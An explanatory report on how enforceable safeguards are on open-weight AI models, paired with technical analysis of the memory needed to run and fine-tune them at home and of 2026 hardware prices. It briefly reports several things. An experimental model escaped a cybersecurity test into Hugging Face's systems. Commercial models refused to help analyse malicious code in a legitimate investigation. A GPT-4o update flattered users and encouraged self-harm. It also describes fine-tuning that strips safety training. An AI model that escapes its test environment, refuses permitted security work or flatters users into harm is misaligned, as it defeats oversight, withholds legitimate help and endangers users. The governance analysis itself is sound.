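# Consumer AI hardware and the enforceability of safeguards on open-weight models

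## Open weights, safeguards and what it means to enforce them

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are available for anyone to download, run and change. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and users reach it only through a website, an app or a programming interface. Developers of both kinds add safeguards against dangerous uses, such as getting help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The provider of a hosted model can monitor how well those safeguards work and fix them. With an open-weight model, control of the safeguards passes to whoever downloads it, who may be running it on a gaming PC with no internet connection. Whether a safeguard can still restrict that person depends on where the safeguard is located and what enforcing it means.

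### Weights, training and inference

Language models are neural networks, programs that pass data through many layers of connected nodes. A weight is the strength of one connection, and a large model has billions of them. During training, an algorithm feeds the model examples and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

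Inference and fine-tuning cost far less than the initial training. Inference means running a trained model to get answers from it, without changing its weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Developers fine-tune their own models to make them useful and well behaved, but anyone with the weights can use the same procedure. The expensive initial training happens once, and the resulting file of weights costs almost nothing to copy.

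Newspapers often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model. This hardly matters for safeguards, because the weights are the part a person needs to repurpose a model, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out.

Open-weight models do not always run locally. As the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* notes, a company can also run a published model in the cloud for its customers, and can check and log their use much as any other host can. Enforcement is hard in the narrower case where a person keeps the model file on their own machine.

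### Where safeguards sit

A model such as GPT-5 is one part of a product such as ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat window, content processing and web access. Some safeguards are built into the model or the surrounding system, while others exist only as written rules in licences and laws.

Refusal training is the most familiar safeguard built into a model's weights. The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests, and because this changes the weights themselves, anyone who downloads the model and runs it unaltered gets the refusals too. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call safety training the only mitigation that continues to apply after release. The framework was produced jointly by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. But anyone who downloads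 a model can also fine-tune it, and a small number of harmful examples is enough to undo the safety training.

Their statement is a little too strong, because the same framework recommends another safeguard that is built into the weights. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and there is nothing to switch off. Filtering does not prevent a person from adding the missing ability later, but they have to teach it to the model or supply the information during use, for example by connecting the model to a collection of documents.

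Most safeguards on a hosted model are separate from the model itself. Filters screen questions and answers, while the provider checks who opens an account and looks for suspicious patterns of use. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) also lists limiting the rate of use, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model. A developer loses all these powers over any copy that someone downloads. It can still publish a filter alongside the weights, which Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) think is valuable, but they add in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially disable it. The filter is a separate program that the user can choose not to run. It helps a business that wants to avoid accidents but does little against anyone who wants to remove it. Labels on AI-generated content have the same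 weakness. A host can add a watermark to text or images before they leave its servers, but a person running the model at home can skip that step.

A licence's text can stay with a model after download, but it may not restrict how the model is used or be enforceable. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing them, as of January 2026. Only 21.2% came with an acceptable use policy, and 61.4% carried permissive software licences such as Apache 2.0, which grant rights too broad to leave legal room for banning particular uses. Where a policy exists, it binds users only if they have agreed to it or had proper notice of it, and US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. It is also unclear whether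 copyright, on which these licences rest, covers model weights.

Public evidence of restrictions fades further as people build new models from old ones. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) audited more than 2.1 million model repositories on Hugging Face and found that this evidence halved with every 1.31 steps of derivation, where one step is one model made from another.

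Licences can still restrain companies, which will probably comply because breaking the terms exposes them to legal risk, as *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) argues. An army or an anonymous individual has less to fear from legal action. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its Llama models, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted them.

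Laws, unlike licences, bind people who haven't agreed to them. A statute can place duties on a developer before release, or on someone who alters a model later. According to Tse and colleagues' summary of the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act, a person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its "provider" if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Criminal law applies to fraud or hacking whatever tool the offender used. These laws still apply after someone downloads a model, but the authorities may then have no way to learn that anyone has broken them.

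### Three tests of enforcement

Enforcement, as used here, requires someone who can detect a breach, trace it to a person or organisation, and stop or punish it. Some safeguards work without enforcement. If a model never learned certain information, that gap limits users even when nobody is monitoring them. Refusal training would also work this way if users could not remove it, so researchers work on tamper resistance, a measure of how much retraining or editing a safeguard survives. Rules and monitoring, however, need someone to notice breaches and act on them.

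A hosted model can pass all three tests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company disrupted misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, investigators identified more than 20 organisations targeted by an espionage group whose methods and choice of victims fitted Russian state espionage. The company cut off the activity and, where appropriate, passed intelligence to the authorities. It also banned accounts in five cases of biological research with possible weapons uses, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The company could do all this because the models ran on servers under its control.

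Passing the tests does not guarantee a quick result. Anthropic also describes criminals who stole another company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key makes attackers harder to trace because their activity first appears to come from the key's owner.

Another objection, raised in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), is that harmful fine-tuning is not limited to downloaded models. Many providers let customers fine-tune hosted models, and the paper cites research that used fine-tuning to break the safeguards of both the hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open-weight Llama 2. This is true, but a provider that sells fine-tuning receives the training examples, runs the job itself and can close the account, so it has an opportunity to notice abuse, although it may miss it.

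Now take one person with a downloaded model, a computer at home and no network connection.

The developer cannot detect misuse on a person's own machine, because the machine sends back no record of retraining or of what the person asks the model. Tracing misuse afterwards is hardly easier. A harmful text or program carries no account name, and retraining may have removed any mark the developer built in. Researchers are developing ways to tell which original model a variant descends from, but these methods identify the model, not the user.

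A developer cannot stop someone from using an open-weight model they have already downloaded, because there is no way to recall it. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when they wrote.

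Punishment is still possible, but more limited. If the person uses the model to defraud someone, the police can investigate the fraud as they would any other, and a seized computer may show what part the model played. The person can then be punished for the fraud, but only after the harm is done. If the person removes the safeguards and does nothing further, the breach goes undetected.

Few real cases are this clear-cut. The person had to get the file from somewhere and buy the machine, and may have rented a bigger one for the retraining. Each time, they dealt with somebody who could have asked a question or refused.

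### The chain from published weights to harm

Misuse by an individual depends on a sequence of events, and at each step some company or government can prevent, detect or punish it.

| Link | What has to happen | Lever | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | A developer releases a capable model | Tests and conditions before release | Developers, legislators |
| A way to obtain them | The person finds a copy and downloads it | Takedowns, access checks, licence terms | Hosting platforms, developers |
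| A machine | The person buys or rents enough computing power | Controls on chips, customer checks by cloud companies | Governments, chip makers, cloud companies |
| Retraining | Someone removes the safeguards | Tamper resistance, filtered training data | Developers, before release |
| A harmful act | The person uses the model's output to do damage | Screening of DNA orders, better computer security, criminal law | Suppliers, defenders, police |

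The retraining link is weaker than it looks in the table, because the person who causes harm need not be the one who retrains the model. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into ordinary users who cannot modify weights, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources close to those of an AI company. They worry most about how these groups interact. A capable team can remove the safeguards once and publish the modified model, which ordinary users can then download without doing any retraining themselves. Casper and colleagues report that there are already thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

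This makes the platforms where people find models more important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers the removal of a model from Hugging Face or GitHub a significant barrier for many casual wrongdoers, though a motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Tse and colleagues regard distribution platforms and the businesses that deploy the models as the main remaining means of control after release. *The Open-Weight Paradox* focuses on computing infrastructure instead, on the grounds that a retrained model does nothing until it runs on somebody's hardware.

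Both proposals rely on an intermediary, but a person who already has the model file and a machine that can run it no longer needs one. Rules about release, hosting and hardware mostly affect models not yet published, copies not yet made and machines not yet sold. For a model already on a home disk, the only remaining safeguards are those the developer was able to build into the weights and defences at the point where the harm would occur.

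### What open weights are good for

Every enforcement measure also affects people who mean no harm and have good reasons to want open weights, the clearest of which is privacy. Someone who runs a model on their own device can work with medical notes or legal files without sending them to another company's servers. Any measure that made a local model send out reports on its user would take away that privacy.

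Some research on how models work internally requires direct access to the weights, which a hosted interface does not give. Outsiders who have the weights can also check a developer's safety claims for themselves. A community whose language the large companies neglect can fine-tune a published model for that language without paying to train one from scratch.

Price matters to a much larger group. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes open models, which customers can host themselves, as lower-priced rivals to the closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall) reports that, according to Mozilla's figures, seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight.

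Finally, a user who holds the weights does not depend on a provider that may raise its prices, withdraw the model or refuse a request. Hall gives an example from the summer of 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code because of their safety restrictions. It completed the investigation with a Chinese open-weight model.

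## How much memory it takes to run and retrain a model

Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, and ran it on its own infrastructure, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, puts the model at 744 billion parameters (in practice, the same as weights). At 4 bits each, they need 372 GB of memory, while the top gaming graphics card has 32 GB. The amount of memory in a home machine determines which models it can run at a useful speed, and the speed of that memory largely determines how fast they run. Processor speed matters less, because the processor is idle much of the time while weights arrive from memory.

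### From parameters to gigabytes

A file of weights is a long list of numbers. The memory it needs depends on how many numbers there are and how many bits each one takes:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each. A model with 32 billion parameters then needs 32 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 64 billion bytes, or 64 GB, of memory. At 4 bits it needs 16 GB, which fits on a graphics card in a gaming PC.

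Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, shrinks the model from 64 GB to 16 GB. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes how this works in llama.cpp, a free program that many people use to run models at home. The program's simplest 4-bit format divides the weights into blocks of 32, stores one scale for each block, and replaces each weight with a whole number from −8 to 7. To use a weight, the program multiplies its whole number by the block's scale. If the scale is 0.01, the program stores a weight of 0.0337 as 3 and reads it back as 0.03. Each extra bit roughly halves the gap between neighbouring values, and therefore the typical rounding error.

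Real files are somewhat larger than the formula predicts, because the scales take space and the program keeps some parts of the model at higher precision. In Kurt's tests, a popular 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, shrank the file by 69% rather than the predicted 75%. At that ratio, the 32-billion-parameter model would need nearly 20 GB.

### What quantization costs in quality

In most measurements, rounding every weight to 4 bits does little harm. Kurt compressed Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, in 13 ways and ran each version through five tests, covering school mathematics, general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and following instructions. The average score was 69.47 at 16 bits and 69.15 in the 4-bit Q4_K_M format. In the harshest 3-bit format, the average fell to 65.49 and the mathematics score fell from 77.63 to 68.31. Two 5-bit versions scored slightly higher than the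 original, which Kurt says may be noise, so the drop of a third of a point at 4 bits may be noise too.

Quantization might reduce accuracy more in models that reason at length before answering, since small errors can build up over thousands of words. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested this on models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. With the better methods, 4-bit weights lowered scores by about one percentage point. At 3 bits, the smallest model lost more than ten points. Losses on the hardest competition mathematics were up to four times those on primary-school problems. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) has similar figures for a small reasoning model, which averaged 63.5 at 16 bits, 65.2 and 62.2 under two methods at 4 bits, and 56.0 and 57.3 under the same methods at 3 bits.

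Other results are less favourable. On medical question sets, *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found negligible loss at 8 bits but a substantial loss at 4 bits, which varied considerably between models. That study used a single quantization method and tuned it on Wikipedia text, which may have been a poor match for medical questions. *Towards Green AI* (2026) compared several methods and found that the loss at 4 bits depended on the method and the task, and was smaller in larger models. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) also reports that losses in small models are often too large to ignore, and uses further training to recover the lost accuracy.

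By contrast, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) found no clear difference between 4-bit and 16-bit models on practical work. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, they tested models of 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters on 15 data-processing tasks, using a single 24 GB consumer card and letting the models run and correct their own code. At 4 billion parameters, the 4-bit version succeeded more often than the 16-bit version (77.3% against 69.3%), but with 75 attempts each, the margin of error was wide.

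The same 8 GB of memory can hold a 4-billion-parameter model at its full 16-bit precision or a 16-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. Liu and colleagues found that larger quantized models gave better accuracy for the time they took than smaller unquantized ones. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) found that 4 bits gave the best balance between size and reliability, which includes how well a model's uncertainty matches its mistakes. Four bits is therefore a reasonable default for estimating what a home machine can run, with more caution for very small models and very hard tasks.

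### The memory a conversation takes

The weights are not the only thing in memory. Models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token in the conversation, each layer of the model stores two lists of numbers: a key, which later tokens use to find relevant earlier ones, and a value, which carries the content they retrieve. This store is the key-value cache. It saves the model from processing the whole conversation again for each new token, but it grows with every token. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, gives its size:

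cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

Key-value heads are parallel units within a layer, each with its own keys and values. Models of nearly equal size can need very different amounts of memory to store these. By Chen's figures, Qwen-2.5-7B needs 56 KB per token and Mistral-7B needs 128 KB, because Qwen has fewer layers and half as many key-value heads.

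A 32-billion-parameter model might have 64 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each. Storing the keys and values at 16 bits per number takes 256 KB per token. A conversation of 32,768 tokens, about the length of a short novel, therefore adds 8.6 GB. With a realistic 4-bit model file of nearly 20 GB, the total is about 28 GB, which fits on a 32 GB card but not on a 24 GB one. So a given machine may not have enough memory for the very long documents a model is advertised as accepting.

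Users can also reduce memory use by quantizing the cache, and Liu and colleagues found almost no loss in quality at 4 bits with a suitable method. Newer model designs also store less per token. According to *BOOST* (2026), DeepSeek R1's cache takes only 1 GB per user for 32,000 tokens, compared with 670 GB for the model's weights.

### Why memory bandwidth limits speed

An ordinary model uses every weight to produce each token, so the machine has to read the whole file from memory each time. A 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits reads 140 GB to write one token, as *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) works out. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second, therefore sets a ceiling:

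tokens per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

*Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) shows that a desktop processor is mostly idle while a model generates text. A typical one can perform about a trillion operations a second, but its memory delivers only about 50 GB a second, so it would need 20 operations per byte to stay busy. A 4-bit weight occupies half a byte and is used in only two operations, one multiplication and one addition, which makes four operations per byte. Four fifths of the processor's capacity therefore goes unused, and doubling its speed would not make the model generate text any faster.

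When a model reads a prompt, however, arithmetic becomes the limit, because the machine can process all the tokens in parallel and reuse each weight many times, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A faster processor therefore helps someone who feeds in long documents and wants short answers.

Consumers choose between fast memory and plentiful memory. NVIDIA lists 32 GB of memory for its top gaming card, the GeForce RTX 5090, and the hardware site TechPowerUp gives its bandwidth as 1,792 GB a second. For the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, NVIDIA specifies 128 GB of unified memory, shared by the processor and the graphics chip, at 273 GB a second. The ceilings below follow from these figures. They apply to models that use all their weights, and they leave out the conversation cache.

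| Model | Weights | RTX 5090 | DGX Spark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, 4 bits | 16 GB | 112 tokens per second | 17 tokens per second |
| 32 billion parameters, 16 bits | 64 GB | Does not fit | 4 tokens per second |
| 120 billion parameters, 4 bits | 60 GB | Does not fit | 5 tokens per second |

The graphics card is more than six times as fast with a model that fits in its memory, but the desktop can run models that are too large for the card. NVIDIA is now selling this kind of desktop to a wider public. *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now* (Walker, 2026) announced Windows desktops from ASUS, Dell and MSI in November 2026 with up to 128 GB of unified memory, enough for a 120-billion-parameter model.

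Real machines fall short of these ceilings. Chen timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four data-centre chips and found that the models used a smaller share of the available bandwidth on chips with faster memory. With Qwen-2.5-7B, the slowest chip, the L4, reached 81% of its ceiling, while the fastest, the H100, reached 27%. This is partly because each step has a fixed overhead, which takes up a larger share of the total time when reading from memory is faster. The L4's bandwidth of 300 GB a second is close to the DGX Spark's, so the real gap between the two home machines is probably narrower than the table shows.

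The speed gained from using fewer bits also depends on the software. At 16 bits, the L4 took 62 milliseconds per token. At 4 bits, it had a quarter as much data to read, so each token should have taken about a quarter of the time. Of three programs that ran the same model at 4 bits, one took 17 milliseconds per token and the others took 45 and 59.

If part of the model does not fit in fast memory, the machine has to read that part from somewhere slower. *LazyWeights* (2026) includes the time spent reading from storage in its formula for the time per token. Suppose half of a 64 GB model sits on a drive that delivers 7 GB a second. Each token then takes more than four and a half seconds, almost all of it spent reading from the drive. Keeping that half in the PC's ordinary memory, at 50 GB a second, cuts the time to about two thirds of a second, which only a patient user would find usable.

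### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into blocks called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The machine reads only the parameters active for that token. The memory a model needs still depends on its total number of parameters, because the next token may go to different experts and all of them have to be in memory.

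A larger model can read less memory per token than a much smaller one, as Osman's figures for two models from Alibaba's Qwen family show. Qwen 3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up about 199 GB and reads 8.5 GB per token. Qwen 3.6-27B takes up only 13.5 GB, but it is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token, so it reads the full 13.5 GB each time.

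García-Carrasco and colleagues measured the effect on their 24 GB card. The dense 27-billion-parameter model took a median of 85.8 seconds per task. A mixture-of-experts model from the same generation, with 35 billion parameters and about 3 billion active, took 25.7 seconds and succeeded about as often (97.3% of the time, against 96.0% for the dense model). The speedup was smaller than the roughly ninefold reduction in memory reads per token, probably because each task also involved processing prompts and running code.

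Mixture-of-experts models suit unified memory, which is plentiful but slow. On the DGX Spark, memory bandwidth limits the dense 27-billion-parameter model to about 20 tokens a second and the 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model to about 180.

### Retraining on the same machine

Ordinary fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter model adjusts every weight, so the training program has to keep several numbers in memory for each one. The weight takes 2 bytes at 16 bits. Its gradient, which indicates how to change the weight to reduce the error, takes another 2. The program also keeps a more precise 4-byte copy of the weight, so that very small changes are not lost to rounding. Adam, the usual method for turning gradients into changes, keeps two running averages of 4 bytes each. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, or 512 GB for the whole model, eight times what it takes to run it at 16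 bits.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this by leaving the original weights alone. A layer's weights form tables of numbers, or matrices. For each matrix W, LoRA adds the product of two much thinner matrices and trains only those:

new weights = W + BA

If W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, it contains about 26.2 million numbers. B has 5,120 rows and, say, 16 columns, while A has 16 rows and 5,120 columns. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix of the same shape as W, but B and A together contain only 2 × 5,120 × 16 = 163,840 numbers, about 0.6% as many. Here 16 is the rank, which limits how complicated the change to W can be. LoRA relies on the observation that adapting a finished model, for example to a new writing style, usually takes a fairly simple change.

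B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins. LoRA at rank 16, applied to every large matrix in a typical model of this size, trains about 134 million numbers, or 0.4% of the total. These need 2.1 GB at 16 bytes each. The frozen weights still take up 64 GB, but they need no extra memory for gradients or running averages.

QLoRA reduces memory use further by quantizing the frozen weights to 4 bits, while the small added matrices stay at higher precision. Tim Dettmers and colleagues introduced it in 2023 and used it to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB card.

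| Task with a 32-billion-parameter model | Weights | Added for training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running it at 16 bits | 64 GB | None | 64 GB |
| Running it at 4 bits | 16 GB | None | 16 GB |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64 GB | 448 GB | 512 GB |
| LoRA | 64 GB | 2 GB | 66 GB |
| QLoRA | 16 GB | 2 GB | 18 GB |

These totals leave out the intermediate results that the program stores while it processes each training example. Those results can add several gigabytes, and they take up more memory when the examples are longer or the program handles more of them at once. The program can save memory by discarding most of these results and recomputing them when needed, but training then takes longer. The historian could expect the job to fit on a 32 GB card if the letters are of ordinary length.

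The resulting file is about 270 MB at 16 bits, small enough to share easily. Anyone who has the original model can load the file alongside it, or add BA to W once and save a complete new model that runs as fast as the original.

NVIDIA advertises that one DGX Spark desktop can run models of up to 200 billion parameters and fine-tune models of up to 70 billion. At 16 bits, 70 billion parameters would need 140 GB, more than the machine has, so the fine-tuning figure must be based on quantized weights or something similar.

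Retraining a model, then, takes little more memory than running it. A limit on home hardware tight enough to prevent someone from removing a 32-billion-parameter model's safeguards by retraining it would also come close to preventing them from running it.

### Kimi K3 and the limit of home machines

The largest open-weight models need far more memory than consumer machines have. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters that uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026). At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up 1,400 GB, about the total memory of eleven 128 GB machines.

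The actual files are bigger. Hugging Face lists a copy at 1.56 TB, which would take thirteen such machines. hudabey explains most of the difference in *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a version of the model converted for home software. Only the experts, which make up 2.72 trillion of the parameters, are stored at 4 bits, and the rest stay at 16. The shared scales also take up space. Moonshot trained the model to work at this precision and released no higher-precision version, so the files already include the usual saving from quantization. Going down to 2 bits would still leave about 700 GB, with an unknown loss of quality.

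NVIDIA supports linking at most four DGX Sparks, which gives 512 GB of memory in total. GLM 5.2 needs 372 GB, so it would fit. It activates only 40 billion parameters per token, so a single machine's memory bandwidth would allow at most about 14 tokens a second, before any delay from the links between machines. A determined enthusiast could therefore run the model that Hugging Face used. Kimi K3 would need three times the memory of that cluster. It has 104 billion active parameters, according to Moonshot AI, or about 52 GB to read for each token at 4 bits. Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used in data centres. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but nearly everyone who wants to run or retrain it has to rent the hardware from a company that can refuse them.

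## What local AI hardware costs and who can get it

Memory determines which models a home machine can run, and in 2026 it became scarce. The price of the top gaming card rose from about $2,500 to about $6,600 in the year to November 2026, and the official price of NVIDIA's 128 GB desktop rose by almost half in the autumn. Higher prices might help enforcement by keeping large models off private machines where nobody can monitor them.

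### The RTX 5090 since its launch

NVIDIA announced the GeForce RTX 5090 in January 2025 at $1,999, and at first the price rose slowly. In September 2025 a buyer could find one for $2,250 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*). Two months later the price was $2,500 (Tom's Hardware, *$1,000 bought an RTX 5080 in November 2025*, 2026). By 1 September 2026 the cheapest new RTX 5090 in the United States cost $4,999. In Germany the price of one version had risen from €2,249 to €4,850 in a year, including €800 in the last month.

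Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* gives the card's median price in June 2026 as $4,299 and its lowest online price in early September as $5,199. Within two weeks, the large retailers had sold nearly all their own stock. By 14 September, only third-party sellers had the card, and most of them wanted between $6,500 and $9,500. A few asked slightly less, but buying from them was risky. The seller with the cheapest card on Amazon, at $6,395, had a string of recent reviews about orders that never arrived.

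Stock returned in the autumn at about the price the cheaper third-party sellers had been asking. *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that on 15 November the retailer Newegg had 21 versions of the card and sold 11 of them itself. Prices started at $6,599, which is 3.3 times the launch price. The cheaper cards may have sold out again by 26 November, when Athow (2026), in *The cheapest RTX 5090 PC this Black Friday is somehow $8,299*, described a complete computer at $8,299 as costing barely more than the card by itself.

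Some buyers paid less. Walmart had an MSI RTX 5090 for $4,299 in late September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Get this spiffy, stealthy MSI RTX 5090 for just $4,299*. NVIDIA has also run a sort of lottery in which people with older accounts can win the chance to buy its own version at the official price, according to Hunt of the news site Windows Central.

Prices of cheaper cards rose too. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), published on 2 November, recorded the lowest in-stock price of each current model in ten countries and found that prices had risen by 35% in three months. TechSpot's earlier round found an increase of nearly 15% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Wccftech (2026), so the rise was speeding up. Most buyers will have paid more than the surveyed prices, because the survey takes only the cheapest card of each model in each country.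 For the same reason, the results can change sharply when one retailer sells out. The RTX 5050, NVIDIA's cheapest current card, went from $310 to $420 in the United States in a single month but rose only a little in most of the other countries.

The 16 GB RTX 5080 launched at $999 but reached $2,000 in late October, as much as the RTX 5090 had cost at launch (Stockton, 2026, *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*). During the sales at the end of November, the lowest price Kampman found that week was still $1,799 (2026, *This $1799 MSI RTX 5080 is the cheapest we've seen all week*). A 24 GB version, if it exists, would give home users a cheaper way to run a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. It was rumoured for January 2027, but TechRadar's *The 'probability is extremely high' that Nvidia's rumored RTX 5080 Super has* relays a Taiwanese report that NVIDIA has delayed it.

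### Desktops with unified memory

Unified-memory desktops held their prices for longer. NVIDIA's DGX Spark launched at $3,999 with 128 GB, and buyers could still find one near that price in September 2026, although NVIDIA's recommended price was $4,699. On 2 October the 128 GB version went up to $6,995, as Funk (2026) reports in *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*. NVIDIA also introduced a 64 GB version, which Dell sells for $4,999, more than the 128 GB version cost a month earlier. The 64 GB version has too little memory for some models, such as a 120-billion-parameter model, whose 4-bit file typically takes up about 74 GB.

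Other companies sell 128 GB machines for much less. *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (Voltgrid News, 2026) compared six machines on their makers' US websites on 28 November. The cheapest, from the Chinese company GMKtec, has AMD's Strix Halo chip and cost $3,499.99, $500 less than the DGX Spark at launch. The most expensive, from Dell, has the same GB10 chip as the DGX Spark and cost $7,901. Dell charged $311 less for a similar machine with the RTX Spark, NVIDIA's new chip for Windows PCs. ASUS listed a GB10 machine for $5,999 but had none in stock.

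The table divides each price by the memory that the graphics chip can use. A graphics card bought on its own also needs a PC. The Radeon card's price comes from Tom's Hardware's *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (2026) and dates from August, so it has probably gone up since.

| Machine | Memory | Price | Date in 2026 | Dollars per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMKtec EVO-X2 (Strix Halo) | 128 GB | $3,499.99 | 28 November | 27 |
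| AMD Radeon RX 9060 XT, card only | 16 GB | $449 | August | 28 |
| Beelink GTR9 Pro 495 (Strix Halo) | 128 GB | $4,799 | 28 November | 37 |
| Microsoft Surface RTX Spark Dev Box | 128 GB | $5,999.99 | 28 November | 47 |
| NVIDIA DGX Spark (GB10) | 128 GB | $6,995 | 2 October | 55 |
| Dell Creator Edition (RTX Spark) | 128 GB | $7,590 | 28 November | 59 |
| Dell Pro Precision (GB10) | 128 GB | $7,901 | 28 November | 62 |
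| Dell Pro Max (GB10) | 64 GB | $4,999 | 2 October | 78 |
| RTX 5080, card only | 16 GB | $1,799 | 29 November | 112 |
| RTX 5090, card only | 32 GB | $6,599 | 15 November | 206 |
| Maingear PC with RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $8,299 | 26 November | 259 |

At launch, a gigabyte of memory cost $62 on the RTX 5090 and $31 on the DGX Spark. The card has always cost more per gigabyte, and the difference has grown from two times to nearly four. But the card is faster, and its November price works out to less than $4 for each gigabyte per second of memory bandwidth, against about $26 for the DGX Spark. Someone who wants quick answers from a 32-billion-parameter model would still choose the card, while a buyer who wants to run the largest possible model and doesn't mind waiting would choose the GMKtec machine, or several.

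Apple's desktops also have unified memory. The 512 GB configuration of the M3 Ultra Mac Studio cost $9,499 at its launch in March 2025. That is $19 per gigabyte, a lower price per gigabyte than any machine in the table. It has as much memory as four linked DGX Sparks.

### Why memory became scarce

Gaming cards, unified-memory desktops and data-centre accelerators use different types of DRAM, the fast working memory in nearly every computer. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's supply. A factory line making memory for AI accelerators can't make it for gaming cards at the same time, so data-centre orders raise prices for everyone else.

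Tom's Hardware's *GPU price tracking 2026* attributes the rise in card prices to very large memory orders for AI data centres. It also reports an unconfirmed claim that NVIDIA allocates its limited memory according to how much revenue each gigabyte can bring in. The launch prices of one gaming card, the RTX 5060 Ti, show why a company might do that. NVIDIA priced the 8 GB version at $379 and the 16 GB version at $429, so 16 GB of memory could go into two 8 GB cards that sell for a total of $758 or one 16 GB card that sells for $429. In January 2026, when the site reported the claim, the 8 GB cards were still on sale near their launch prices, while cards such as the RTX 5080 were hard to find at a reasonable price. If NVIDIA does allocate memory this way, the shortage is worst for the cards that home users of AI want.

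Some data centres also buy gaming cards. In September, TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026) described large numbers of RTX 5090s going into AI servers instead of gaming PCs.

Memory makers are investing heavily in new factories. But increasingly complex manufacturing limits how quickly new capacity can open, while AI demand keeps growing (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*).

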